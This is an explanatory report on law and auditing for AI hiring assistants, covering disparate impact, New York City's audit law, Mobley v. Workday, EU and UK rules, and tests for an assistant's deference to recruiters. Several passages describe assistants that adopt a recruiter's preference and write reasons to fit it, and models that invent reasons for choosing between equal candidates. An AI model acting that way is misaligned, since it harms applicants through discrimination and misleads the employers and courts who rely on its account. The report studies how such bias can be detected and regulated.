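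The opinion treats disparate impact mainly as a way to uncover hidden intent. Under this approach, according to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an employer would have to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements relate to the job. As Ogletree Deakins notes, the opinion also requires applicants to prove what caused the disparity and to find an equally effective alternative, but they largely carry those burdens already. The greatest change would therefore be in what the employer has to show. At the logistics company, a plausible story about teamwork might be enough to defend the sports requirement.

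However, the opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Employers will probably use the opinion's arguments in court, and judges may or may not accept them.

The EEOC also planned to withdraw its own interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines. Its agenda, which Ogletree Deakins analysed in July 2026, projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, but agencies often miss such dates. If the withdrawal goes ahead, employers will lose the accepted method for showing that a test is job-related, but the statute will still require them to show it. Auditors and judges could keep using the four-fifths rule out of habit, and New York City has its own version.

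Private applicants and state agencies can still sue. But rejected applicants seldom know that software gave them a low score, let alone how it scored everyone else, and the EEOC was the body best placed to find out. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) mentions that the commission had supported the applicants earlier in the screening lawsuit and cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of software. The commission later deleted that guidance.

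### New York City's audit law

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023, according to the city's page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers can use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but employers don't have to provide one.

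The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains the arithmetic. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates, as in the four-fifths calculation. If it gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score for everyone and then works out what share of each group scored above it:

impact ratio = a group's share above the median / the highest group's share above the median

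Auditors must do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. One of the department's worked examples uses invented data for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. That would look tolerable, but the combined table shows 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women above the median, a ratio of 0.33. Some of these groups have a dozen people or fewer, so the example also shows how unstable results for small groups can be.

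Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.33, keep using the tool and still comply, although a plaintiff might use the published figure to support a Title VII claim. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits cover only disparate impact by race and gender, which leaves out age and disability. Auditors also do not have to test what the tool does when a recruiter states a preference.

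Some deferential assistants may fall outside the city's law, because a tool can be less likely to need an audit when it agrees with the recruiter than when it disagrees. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its score, ranking or similar output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose the recruiter preferred Daniel, the assistant agreed, and the company says the recruiter's judgement carried the most weight. The company could argue that it needed no audit, since the output didn't overrule anyone. If the assistant had instead changed the recruiter's mind in favour of Nadia, the law would probably apply.

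Several employers can rely on the same audit of a vendor's tool, provided each has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. This saves money but leaves another gap, because an average of their pooled data can hide how one company's recruiters use the tool.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

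In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to find out why so few people complain or to set up a way to look for violations without waiting for complaints. Candidates can hardly report a missing audit if nobody told them software was involved, so complaints are likely to remain a poor guide to compliance.

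DLA Piper puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, which could add up quickly if the city did start looking.

### California, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut

States have mostly moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. New York State has written disparate impact into its human rights law, although JD Supra notes that the state's courts already accepted disparate impact claims. Four other states have adopted rules aimed at automated decisions.

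| State | Date | Main rule for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 October 2025 | Existing discrimination law applies to automated decision systems, and employers must keep the related records for four years |
| Illinois | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employers must not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, and must tell applicants when they use it |
| Colorado | Passed in 2024 for February 2026, then postponed to 30 June 2026 | As passed, developers and employers must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination |
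| Connecticut | In force since 1 October 2026 | Employers can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim |

California's regulations give employers a reason to test their systems for bias, because whether they did so can count in a lawsuit. The requirement to keep records could matter even more for deference to the recruiter. If the records include the recruiter's instructions and remarks, an applicant's lawyer may be able to see what changed the ranking. From 1 January 2027, covered businesses must also comply with separate California privacy rules if they use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions such as hiring. Those rules may not cover an assistant that only advises a recruiter.

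The Illinois law covers discriminatory effects, so an employer can violate it without intending to discriminate. It also forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

Colorado's law was the most ambitious of the four. As first passed, it required employers to manage the risks of their systems, assess their impact and give rejected applicants an explanation and a chance to appeal. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 so that they could reconsider it in that year's session. The date and the duties may both have changed since, so an employer would need to check the current statute.

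Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls the provision in Connecticut's SB 5 the strictest employer-liability rule in any state. That may overstate the change, because federal law already holds employers responsible for the hiring they delegate, and "the software decided" has never been a reliable defence. But the provision should stop Connecticut employers from spending the first year of a lawsuit arguing about that defence.

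### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley v. Workday, which produced the 2024 ruling, has tested these rules more than any other lawsuit. Workday sells human-resources software, including tools that compare applications with vacancies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

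Mobley sued Workday, the software vendor, rather than the employers, so the court first had to decide whether the employment statutes cover a software company. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), one weakness was that Mobley hadn't said whether the tools applied the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or some combination.

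Mobley filed a new complaint against Workday, and in July 2024 Judge Lin let most of it proceed. The federal statutes define an employer to include its agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. By contrast, she said, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommended some candidates and rejected others.

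Judge Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical case in which a vendor designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the screening. In this case, no one would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be.

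A deferential assistant reverses that situation, because the bias starts with the employer's recruiter and the vendor may not know about it. The employer would still be responsible for the recruiter's conduct. The vendor would probably not be liable for intentional discrimination, but it might be liable for disparate impact if its tool turned recruiters' preferences into rankings that disadvantaged a group.

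Mobley's complaint made an allegation of this kind, that the recommendation tool "caters to the prejudicial preferences of the client-employer". Workday argued that, if so, the tool works differently for every employer and there is no single practice to challenge. Judge Lin replied that a common component could still be discriminating despite those differences, and that more than 100 rejections across many industries made this plausible. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated against anyone. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* (2026) reports Workday's denial.

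In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join a collective action, a group lawsuit that each person must opt into. More plaintiffs joined, adding claims of sex discrimination and further claims of disability discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* describes a ruling of 22 June 2026 in which the judge also allowed claims under California's employment law. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and she held that this was enough of a connection to the state, even for applicants elsewhere. She also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were, because under California law an agent can be directly liable for its own part in hiring.

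The same ruling let one woman pursue a disability claim based on proxies. She has asthma and has survived cancer, according to HR Dive, and she alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of disability such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. Judge Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff hadn't asked for permission to add it. In July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring age claims for disparate impact, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Courts therefore remain split on that question.

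Applicants have had less success getting information. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had curated the data. Lawyers already advise employers to run such tests through counsel. Such confidentiality may encourage companies to look for bias, since they can do so without handing evidence to an opponent, but the people most affected by the results may never see them.

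Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two court filings that Workday made against the group claims on 10 November 2026. One opposes the plaintiffs' motion for nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of applicants. The other asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If Workday wins, those people would have to pursue their claims individually, and few would have enough at stake to justify paying for the experts they'd need.

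Workday's main argument is that it made none of the decisions. Two different companies built the three tools in dispute, customers choose whether to turn them on and how to configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from an employer in Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011). About 1.5 million women had tried to sue over pay and promotion, but local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion, and the Court found no common practice linking the claims.

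Deference could help a vendor here, because the more closely a tool follows each recruiter, the more its results differ between employers and the harder it is to show that one practice harmed all the applicants. The applicants could answer that the tool's general tendency to adopt the recruiter's preference is itself the common practice. They would still have to show that this tendency disadvantages a protected group overall, and recruiters may favor different groups.

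The fact that recruiters make the final decision is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment made every choice themselves but mostly followed biased advice. A judge would want to know how often recruiters at these companies depart from the software's recommendation and whether they look at candidates it ranked low.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. It says that plaintiffs reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The first point could decide many individual claims, because the software can't have caused the rejection of someone it never scored. The comparison is less persuasive. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so both groups of employers would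 produce those outcomes even if the tools had considerably lowered some people's chances. Finding an effect would require comparing how often similar applicants advanced with and without the tools.

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the company handed over contained no ages. On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion for nationwide classes and Workday's motion to break up the age collective.

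## What do European Union and United Kingdom law require?

If the logistics company were hiring in Lyon or Leeds, Nadia could bring a discrimination claim much as she could in the United States. Data protection law would also help her, because it restricts decisions that software makes without real human involvement. In Lyon, the EU's AI Act will eventually regulate the hiring assistant itself. The UK kept the EU's equality and data protection rules after Brexit, but it has since loosened the rule on automated decisions and has no equivalent of the AI Act.

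### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU directives forbid employers to discriminate by sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation, and each member state writes these rules into its own law. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination based on these characteristics and a few others.

Direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment in US law, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Employers can rarely justify it unless it concerns age or the job truly requires a person with that characteristic. They can also discriminate directly without knowing it. In Nagarajan v London Regional Transport (1999), the House of Lords held that interviewers could unlawfully penalise a man for his earlier complaints of race discrimination without realising that the complaints had influenced them.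 It reasoned the same way about direct discrimination. A recruiter who sincerely thinks Daniel fits better, and has never noticed their own preference for men, could therefore break British law. American courts are divided on such cases.

Under both EU and British law, Nadia would still have to prove facts from which a court could infer discrimination, such as that she was better qualified and that the criteria changed late in the process. If she did, the employer would have to prove that her sex played no part.

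Suppose again that an unbiased operations director chose Daniel after reading a comparison skewed by the recruiter's remark. In CLFIS v Reynolds (2015), the English Court of Appeal held that a manager who innocently relies on a tainted report doesn't discriminate, but the person who supplied the report may have done so, and the employer can be liable for that. Nadia would have to base her claim on the recruiter's remark and show that her sex was a reason for it. No British court seems to have considered how this applies when the remark influences the decision-maker through a language model's output.

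Indirect discrimination, like disparate impact, concerns neutral rules that disadvantage a group. The main difference from US law is who has to prove whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

| | US disparate impact | EU and British indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants must show | A particular practice causes a disparity | A practice puts their group at a particular disadvantage |
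| The employer must show | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means (in Britain, "proportionate" means) |
| A less harmful alternative | Applicants must identify one | The employer must show that none would have done |

The company could easily name a legitimate aim for its "must have played team sports" requirement, since warehouse managers have to work in teams. It would then have to show that the requirement achieves this aim and that nothing less harmful would. Asking for evidence of leading a team would work at least as well, so the defence would probably fail. A court also weighs the benefit to the employer against the harm to the group, so a requirement that slightly improved hiring could still fail if it excluded many women. Saving money isn't a sufficient justification by itself.

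Neither EU nor UK law uses a fixed threshold like the four-fifths rule. Applicants also don't have to explain how the disadvantage arises, which is important when the software is opaque. In Essop v Home Office (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of their White colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference. An applicant who could show that an AI assistant shortlists fewer women therefore wouldn't have to show why the model does so, though few applicants can get the figures.

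### What the AI Act requires of vendors and employers

The AI Act works largely like product safety law, with the strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for advertising jobs to selected people, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. *Recital 57* sets out the reasons, including the risk of perpetuating past discrimination against women, certain age groups, disabled people and others. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated matching and ranking tool as an example.

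A tool may still be classified as high-risk when a recruiter makes the final decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that, under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a tool may be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that human involvement matters only as evidence that the tool does narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improves work a person has already completed.

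These exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people, and the EU's definition of profiling includes automated analysis of someone's performance at work. A comparison of two candidates' abilities would almost certainly count. A vendor therefore probably couldn't use the last exception for a request such as "Write up why we are going with Daniel", even if it argued that the recruiter had already decided and the model only improved the write-up.

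The Act divides the duties between the provider (usually the vendor) and the deployer (here, the employer). The employer's column comes mainly from the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

| Subject | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears dangerous |
| Data | Check training and test data for bias | Make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative |
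| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Supply instructions that cover the system's limitations | Tell candidates that it is using the system |

An employer that builds its own system can be both provider and deployer, as CDT (2025), a digital rights group, points out. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a screening tool may also become a provider, because the Act gives that role to anyone who puts a system to a new, high-risk use. Most private employers do not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. That duty applies only to deployers in public services, banking and insurance, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Don’t allow AI to erode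 workplace trust*.

### Does human oversight cover a model that defers to its user?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

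Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first named in any EU law. The Act gives the provider the duty to make reviewers aware of this bias, which they see as a mismatch because over-reliance also depends on the reviewers' motivation and on how the employer organises their work. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, since proving that someone relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been.

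The automation bias clause concerns what people do with an output, so it doesn't cover a system that relies too much on its user. The recruiter's remark about Daniel influenced the assistant before it produced any output. The usual remedy, warning recruiters not to trust the assistant, could even make things worse, because a recruiter who heeds the warning will presumably fall back on their own judgement, which is where the preference for Daniel came from. The power to override the output doesn't help either when the output already matches the recruiter's view.

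Other parts of the Act come closer to covering deference to the recruiter. A tendency to agree with recruiters is a limitation that a vendor could measure and disclose, and a vendor can easily foresee that recruiters will tell an assistant whom they like. The employer's duty about input data may fit best. "I liked Daniel" is input that the company controls, and it isn't relevant to choosing an operations manager if it rests only on a shared football league. These are only arguments, since none of the provisions mentions deference. But a recital in the 2026 regulation that amended the Act acknowledges that deployers' actions can also cause harmful biases.

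### When the duties start

These duties don't yet apply to recruitment systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The technical standards that vendors need and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule.

The duties won't apply to a system already on the market before that date unless its design later changes significantly, and this exemption extends to further copies of the same type and model. Vendors often replace the language model inside a product, and it isn't clear whether this would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

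A change that has already taken effect lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and they must secure the data and delete it afterwards. An employer wouldn't need this permission to run a matched-candidate test with invented applicants, but might need it to check how an assistant had treated real applicants of different ethnic groups. The regulation doesn't require employers to do either.

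### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Data protection law already restricts automated hiring decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejection of a job application is a standard example of a significant effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

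A vendor might hope to avoid the rule because it only supplies a score, and an employer because a person makes the final choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

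The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency could decline to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

Although the case was about credit, its reasoning seems to fit a vendor that labels applicants "recommend" or "do not recommend". Workday's main defence in California, that its customers make the decisions, would be weaker under this rule. It is uncertain how heavily an employer must rely on a score for the rule to apply. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed severely biased advice nearly as consistently.

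The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new provisions have applied since 5 February 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Recruitment Rewired* (2026). The old limits on automated decisions now cover only those that use sensitive data. Employers can automate other decisions as long as they tell candidates, let them respond, and let them challenge the result and have a person review it. British courts can take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because the EU's Court of Justice issued it after Brexit.

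The UK act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that a reviewer must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

In an example from the ICO, a tool rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person issued them. The same hiring process can therefore include some solely automated rejections and others that are not. If Nadia reached the interview and the recruiter weighed her answers, the rule probably wouldn't apply to her rejection,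 but it would apply to people the assistant had ranked too low for anyone to read.

Many tools let the recruiter decide how much weight each quality gets. The ICO doesn't count this as human involvement, because the recruiter sets the weights long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. By the same logic, a preference that the assistant inferred from last year's shortlists wouldn't count either.

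In the ICO's view, the rule doesn't cover simple yes-or-no questions, because software that enforces a fixed requirement doesn't evaluate anyone. If the company turned its team-sports requirement into such a question, applicants who failed it would have to rely on equality law.

### What the Information Commissioner found

In 2024, the ICO audited several companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred people's gender or ethnicity from their names, or collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* reports that one provider claimed only that its accuracy was "at least better than random".

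The ICO made almost 300 recommendations. It asked vendors to monitor their tools for accuracy and bias, collect less data, and explain to candidates how they use it.

*Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's follow-up in March 2026, drew on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR staff reported automating rejections entirely.

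Many of the employers hadn't fully assessed whether their process was fair. The chapter on *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes one that had no record of how often its reviewers offered a job to someone the tool had rated red. Without that figure, an employer would struggle to show that its reviewers do more than approve the software's choices. Better-run employers reviewed their results for bias every month. Some had restricted what hiring managers could see and do in the tool, which the ICO thought made it harder for managers to introduce their own bias. This is the closest the report comes to discussing deference.

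The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, now expects employers either to ensure real human involvement in the decision about every candidate or to accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. It asked vendors to review how they design and market their tools, and suggested that they may need to give customers new advice about human involvement. *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (ICO, 2026) adds that 16 organisations the regulator had written to have committed to act on its recommendations.

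These findings are limited because the ICO studied the employers' procedures without conducting a formal investigation or examining what happened to candidates. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than most.

The ICO's main concern is that people contribute too little to the decision. A deferential assistant raises the opposite problem, because its analysis adds little to what the recruiter already thought. The recruiter who wrote "I liked Daniel" has the authority and competence to change the result, and uses both, so the decision would still easily pass the test of meaningful human involvement.

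### If the model wrote its reasons to fit the choice

Suppose Nadia brings a claim, and the company produces a page of reasons that the assistant wrote for choosing Daniel. The company's records show that the recruiter had already told the assistant which candidate they preferred.

A court would want to know why the recruiter chose him. Reasons that a model wrote afterwards show how someone could defend the choice, but they don't show that anyone relied on them at the time. If the company has to prove that Nadia's sex played no part, interview notes and criteria it set in advance would help it far more. A comparison that misstated her record could hurt the company, because a false explanation can itself support an inference of discrimination.

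Nadia might find the remark without suing, because people in the EU and the UK can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. In Nowak (2017), the Court of Justice held that personal data includes an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. A recruiter's request to compare Nadia with Daniel would seem to count as her personal data too, although the company could withhold some of what the request revealed about Daniel.

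She may also be entitled to an explanation. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the Court held that a person subject to an automated decision can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR. This right covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, though applicants probably can't use it until the rules for recruitment systems start to apply. An accurate explanation here would be that the recruiter preferred Daniel and the assistant then argued for him, so the company couldn't meet the requirement by handing over only the assistant's argument.

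A company that hasn't kept the prompts may be unable to show the order of events. The Act's six-month minimum for logs could run out long before a court hears the claim, and the logs may not contain every remark. Missing information doesn't necessarily protect an employer. In Danfoss (1989), a case about an opaque pay system, the Court of Justice held that once women had shown that they were paid less than men on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. In Meister (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against the employer.

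The company would be in a much better position if it could show a comparison of the candidates that the assistant made before being told whom the recruiter preferred.

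## How can an audit detect deference to the recruiter?

The logistics company could rerun the comparison of Nadia and Daniel many times, with and without "I liked Daniel". This would show whether the remark changed the result in their case, but not whether the assistant usually defers to recruiters, or whether that deference hurts women more than men. To answer those questions, the company has to vary the candidate's group and the recruiter's remark independently. Nobody seems to have published this experiment using a recruiter's opinion, though researchers have tried many of its parts.

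### Crossing the candidate with the remark

The auditor starts with a résumé for a real vacancy and makes two copies that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a man's name on copy A and a woman's on copy B. The assistant scores each copy three times: once with no remark from the recruiter, once with a favourable remark and once with an unfavourable one. The auditor makes each request in a new session with the assistant's memory switched off. The scores below are invented.

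| Recruiter's remark | Candidate A | Candidate B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| "Came across really well" | 78 | 73 | 5 |
| "I wasn't convinced" | 67 | 61 | 6 |

The auditor repeats this for many résumés and averages the scores. For a group g and a cue c,

deference shift(g, c) = average score of g with c − average score of g with no cue

differential deference(c) = deference shift(A, c) − deference shift(B, c)

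The praise adds 8 points for A and 3 for B, so the differential deference is 5. If the company interviews everyone who scores at least 75, only A gets an interview. With a cut-off of 72 both would, and with a cut-off of 80 neither would, although the differential deference is 5 in every case. The auditor should therefore calculate both measures for shortlisting rates as well as scores.

The unfavourable remark lowers A's score by 3 points and B's by 9, which again favours A by 6 points. Testing both kinds of remark matters because an assistant might react more strongly to anything a recruiter says about a woman. In that case, B would gain more than A from praise and lose more from criticism, and an auditor who tested only praise would conclude that the assistant favours women.

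Differential deference has a practical advantage over most measures of sycophancy because the auditor doesn't have to decide how many points a recruiter's remark should add. People may disagree about whether "came across really well" justifies 1 point or 8, but if the résumés and the remark are identical, it should add the same number for candidates A and B.

Differences in starting scores can distort comparisons between groups. A candidate who already has 97 can gain only 3 points from praise, so a group that starts higher may seem to benefit less. With an unfavourable cue, the same group may seem to lose more. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment on job advertisements, which comes closest to the crossed test, Black candidates started more than a point ahead of White candidates under the inclusive wording, so their scores had more room to fall when the wording changed. Choosing résumés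 that score near the middle of the scale reduces this problem.

The auditor also has to test the difference between the shifts directly. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that women's scores changed significantly with the style of the advertisement and men's did not. But a significant result for one group and a non-significant one for the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, since the second result may have narrowly missed the threshold. A regression can test the difference in one step:

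score = a + b × (candidate is A) + c × (remark is favourable) + d × (candidate is A and remark is favourable)

In the invented example, a is 70, b is 0, c is 3 and d is 5. The last coefficient is the differential deference.

### A factorial test at a freelance marketplace

Researchers at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, have run a similar but much larger experiment. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the features that vary. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, education, and a first name that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They paired every profile with 16 project descriptions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the chance of hiring for each of the 172,800 pairs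 on a ten-point scale.

A full factorial design separates the effects of features that normally occur together. On a real platform, experienced developers also tend to have better reputations, so it is hard to tell which one raises a model's score. In this design, each level of experience appeared equally often with each reputation. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by up to 2.25 points and having no reputation lowered it by 1.2, while a female or Arabic name made almost no difference on average.

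The model treated some other features slightly differently depending on the group. Having no record on the platform lowered the scores of candidates with Arabic names by 0.07 points more than those of European men, and lacking experience lowered them by 0.07 points less. These effects are tiny, but they have the same mathematical form as differential deference, and a test that compared only the groups' average scores would have missed them.

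The Malt researchers also varied the recruiter's first name to suggest a man or a woman, which had no significant effect. The recruiter never expressed an opinion about a candidate. Testing three versions of the recruiter's opinion (none, favourable and unfavourable) would triple the experiment to 518,400 pairs, but an employer could run a far smaller one by holding most of the other features constant.

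An audit would gain more from varying the jobs and the wording of the remark than from repeating the same question. When Hoffmann and colleagues scored each pair three times, the score changed in only 2.48% of cases. Changing the wording can matter much more. In a small check by Atwell and colleagues on one version of Llama 3.2, a user's "I believe" would move an estimate of 0.5 to about 0.63, while "I'm pretty sure" would move it to about 0.75. Some of that increase may be reasonable, because a confident opinion can be better evidence than a hesitant one. But an auditor who tried only one phrase could report an effect half or twice as large as the one recruiters produce in practice.

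### Including cues that should change the score

The auditor should also add cues that contain real information, such as a candidate's account of dealing with a chemical spill or news of an expired safety certificate. Otherwise, an assistant could pass by ignoring every remark. The invented figures below show how three assistants might respond.

| Assistant | Bare praise | Account of the spill | Expired certificate |
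|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the recruiter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the recruiter's tone | +8 | +8 | −8 |
| Weighs the information | +1 | +6 | −25 |

The informative cues should also have similar effects for both groups. If the spill story raised A by 6 points and B by 2, the assistant would be giving women less credit for the same evidence, much as employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment gave Black applicants less credit for better résumés.

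Before interpreting any of these shifts, the auditor needs to know whether the assistant can recognise a better candidate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this without relying on recruiters' past decisions, which may themselves be biased. They took job descriptions from a public job board and had a model write a résumé that met every listed requirement. They then removed one, two or three of the required qualifications, or added the same number of preferred ones. This produced pairs in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so it was clear which candidate was better.

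Nine models compared these pairs and could decline to choose. When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate about 90% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 47%. When they differed by three, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 99% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 82%. In most mistakes, the model failed to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. The results were somewhat worse with real résumés posted online. All nine models are now well behind the best available.

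Castleman and colleagues also made pairs of equally qualified candidates whose names or professional awards suggested different races or genders. The correct response was to decline to choose. For software jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time and Gemma 3 12B only 37%. Some models described the candidates as equally qualified, then chose one for an invented reason such as better formatting.

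An auditor could next add praise for the weaker candidate to the unequal pairs. Tang and colleagues did something similar with a chief executive's recommendation, but Castleman's pairs would also let the auditor measure the effect of praise in missing qualifications. The auditor could report, for example, that a bare compliment outweighs one missing qualification but not two, which an employer could understand more easily than a shift of 8 points.

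The auditor should include some clearly unsuitable candidates as well as good ones. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit developed at the staffing company ManpowerGroup that does this. A test that used only good candidates could show that the system unfairly marks some people down, but not that it passes unqualified people, which is an obvious risk when a recruiter has a favourite.

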